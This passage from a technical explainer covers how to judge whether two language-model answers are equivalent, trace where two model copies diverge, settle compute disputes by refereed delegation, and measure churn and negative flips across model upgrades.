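*Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model takes the question and both answers and classifies whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It then does the same with the answers swapped.

By this rule, "Feynman was born in Queens" and "Feynman was born in New York City" are different answers. The first entails the second, but someone born in New York City could have been born in Brooklyn. *BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which entailment in one direction is enough as long as neither answer contradicts the other. It counts the two Feynman answers as equivalent, on the grounds that an answer that leaves out a minor detail is often still correct.

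The looser rule matches "Queens" with "New York City", and "New York City" with "Brooklyn", even though "Queens" and "Brooklyn" contradict each other. In a vote, a program that groups matching answers could therefore put all three together or split them in different ways, depending on which pair it compares first. The strict rule avoids this problem if the judge makes no mistakes.

Judges do make mistakes, and more of them on harder comparisons. These are some recent checks:

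- *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts by the model Gemma-2-27b on short factual answers, each compared with a correct one, and found 4% false positives and 1% false negatives. On school maths problems, the same judge tended to accept wrong answers, while GPT-4o rejected many right ones.
- *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a judge of 4 billion parameters with one of 235 billion. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, mostly because the small judge rejected less obvious rewordings.
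- *SciEGQA* (2025) takes the majority verdict of five judges on whether an answer is correct. It reports two evaluations that agreed on 184 of 200 answers, or 92%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80.
- *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) set a harder task, in which the judge had to score how far five answers shared a meaning. It gave exactly the same score as two human experts on 66% of 100 lists, and came within one point on 91%.

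Even a low error rate matters when real disagreements are rare. Suppose two copies give 10,000 pairs of answers, of which 100 differ in meaning, and a judge misses 4% of real differences and wrongly flags 1% of equivalent pairs. It would flag 96 of the 100 real differences and 99 of the 9,900 equivalent pairs, so about half its flags would be wrong. The 1% is uncertain, since it comes from one mistake in 100 verdicts.

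Where possible, it is better to have each model end its answer in a fixed form, such as a number, a date or one of several options, so that an ordinary program can compare the answers. The judge is then needed only for answers that can't be put in a fixed form.

### Finding the cause

An engineer has to reproduce a disagreement before finding its cause. Both copies should receive the same tokens, including the fixed text around the user's message, and use greedy decoding or the same random seed. If the disagreement disappears, the cause was probably an input or setting that the engineer just matched, or something temporary, such as the other requests in the batch.

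The next step is to find the first token that differs and give both copies the same text up to that token. At that point, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens helps show whether rounding caused the difference. Rounding could reverse the order of tokens with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, but is very unlikely to do so at 0.90 and 0.05. A wide gap before the first difference doesn't rule out an earlier fault, because an error can grow for many tokens before it changes one.

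The engineer can then take the working copy and swap in one component at a time from the faulty copy, first only the weights, then only the engine, then only the prompt template, and so on. Pape and colleagues traced Ollama's lower maths score this way. Components can interact, as Ollama's extra token and repetition penalty probably did, so it helps to repeat the test in reverse, putting sound components into the faulty copy one at a time. With six components, the two passes take 12 runs, while trying every combination would take 64.

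If the fault is inside the network, the engineer can compare the two copies' internal values after each layer. In exact replicas, the first layer with a differing bit contains the fault. In copies with benign noise, nearly every layer differs a little, so the engineer has to find the first layer where the difference is larger than it is between fault-free runs. To stop earlier errors from spreading, the engineer can copy the reference's values into the suspect after each layer, as Ma and colleagues did with faulty servers.

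A difference may become visible somewhere other than where it began. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that the differences between two models' internal values typically showed only in the later layers. Measuring a fault can also hide it, as happened with Anthropic's compiler bug and one of the faulty servers.

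### Letting a referee settle the dispute

Layer-by-layer comparison requires one engineer to control both copies. A customer who pays two companies to run the same computation can't inspect their machines, and may be unable to repeat the whole computation. Refereed delegation, proposed by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum in 2013, lets the customer find out which company is wrong by repeating only a tiny part of it.

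The two companies start from the same state and end in different ones, so there must be a step where their states matched before it and differed after it. The referee finds such a step by repeatedly halving the computation. If there are a million steps, it first asks both companies for a hash of their state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, there is a disputed step in the second half, and if not, there is one in the first half. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, about 20 comparisons leave a single step. The referee reruns that step, and the company whose result differs from the rerun is wrong.

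*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to AI models, including their training. A single training step can be too large for the referee to rerun, because the weights alone can be many gigabytes. So Verde first finds the training step where the companies diverge, then the first operation within that step where they diverge, such as one matrix multiplication.

For the first search, each company saves its training state at regular intervals and sends the hashes of all the saved states at once. With fewer than 100 hashes, this is quicker than exchanging them one at a time. The companies then rerun only the disputed interval and save their states more often within it. With 100 intervals per round, three rounds are enough to find one step in a million. For a model of 8 billion parameters, each company repeats about 1% of the training and stores a few terabytes. With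 20 intervals per round, it repeats up to 6% and stores a few hundred gigabytes.

For the second search, each company lists the operations in the disputed step, with hashes of what went into each one and what came out. The referee looks for the first entry that differs, which leaves three possibilities:

1. The companies claim to have performed different operations. The referee checks which one the customer's model specifies.
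2. They used different inputs. The referee checks the hashes against the saved state or the earlier operation that the input came from.
3. They used the same inputs but got different outputs. The referee reruns the operation.

This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

The method requires bitwise reproducible operations. Otherwise, two honest companies with different GPUs would disagree because of rounding, and the referee's result might match neither. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that adds numbers in the same order on different GPUs. It works only at 32-bit precision and with one GPU per company, but large models usually run on many GPUs at lower precision.

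The library also slows the work. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer to answer and 126% longer to fine-tune. With two companies running the model, the customer would pay for about four times the usual computing. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on an older GPU would take more than nine times the usual computing. Cryptographic proofs need no second company, but they require at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation.

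Anchuri and colleagues also describe a refereed method for running models, in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size. Both methods need at least one honest company. If all the companies give the same wrong result, there is no dispute to settle, and if each cheats in a different way, Verde exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong result.

The referee establishes only who ran the agreed program correctly. If the model gives a wrong answer, an honest company will reproduce it exactly. The method can't choose between two separately built channels, or between a model and its compressed copy, because the two in each pair are meant to perform different calculations.

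### When a new version replaces an old one

Developers often settle a disagreement by replacing the faulty or outdated model, which creates a new pair to compare. Churn is the share of inputs on which the old and new versions give different answers. A negative flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong, and a positive flip is one that changes from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips:

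$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

Suppose two upgrades each raise a model's score from 600 to 640 correct answers out of 1,000. The first corrects 70 wrong answers but introduces 30 new errors, while the second corrects 240 and introduces 200. A user who relied on the old model's correct answers would find 5% of them wrong after the first upgrade and a third wrong after the second.

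High churn also makes it harder to tell whether an upgrade is an improvement, as Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues noted in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). If gains and losses were equally likely, the standard deviation of the net gain would be the square root of the total number of gains and losses. The net gain of 40 questions is four standard deviations in the first upgrade (40/10) but about 1.9 in the second (40/21), so the second result could more easily be luck.

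Some churn is unavoidable. The accuracy gain of four percentage points requires at least 4% of the answers to change. Retraining also changes some answers at random, as Ma and colleagues saw when they reshuffled the training data. Developers should therefore compare an upgrade's churn with the churn between two training runs of the same version.

To reduce churn, developers can train the new model towards the old one's answers as well as the correct ones. For a question with a correct answer $y$, the loss can be

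$$(1-\lambda)\,\bigl(-\ln p_{\text{new}}(y)\bigr) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})$$

where KL is the KL divergence with the old model as the reference, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old model pulls. The loss is lowest when the new model's probabilities are a mixture of the correct answer and the old model's probabilities, in the proportions $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

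Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues applied this kind of training to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They found negative flips when a developer replaced the base model beneath a fine-tuned one, even when the fine-tuning stayed the same. Their method trains an extra adapter to keep the new model compatible with the old one. It reduced negative flips by up to 40% in updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2.

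Pulling the new model toward the old one can preserve the old model's errors. Suppose the correct answer is B, but the old model gave A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture gives A 0.35 and B 0.65, so the new model learns the right answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, it gives A 0.56 and B 0.44, so the new model keeps the error. Developers can avoid this by applying the pull only where the old model was right, but that requires knowing the correct answers, so on unlabelled text they can't separate the habits worth keeping from the mistakes.

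More recent work on distillation adds to the objection. Training the new model towards the old model's outputs makes it the old model's student, so an upgrade meant to remove an unwanted trait could pass it on through the subliminal learning that Feng and colleagues studied. The risk is greater if developers train low-rank additions to a shared base model. Keeping the new model close to the old one also makes the two less useful as a pair of channels, because they will share more errors.

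Developers can also let the new model differ from the old one and run both on the same requests before switching. Reviewers then need to read only the answers that changed, since the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the first of the two upgrades above, that would be 100 questions plus any that both versions got wrong with different answers. If the review finds negative flips that matter to particular users, the developer can keep the old version available to them while fixing the new one, though this means running and maintaining both.
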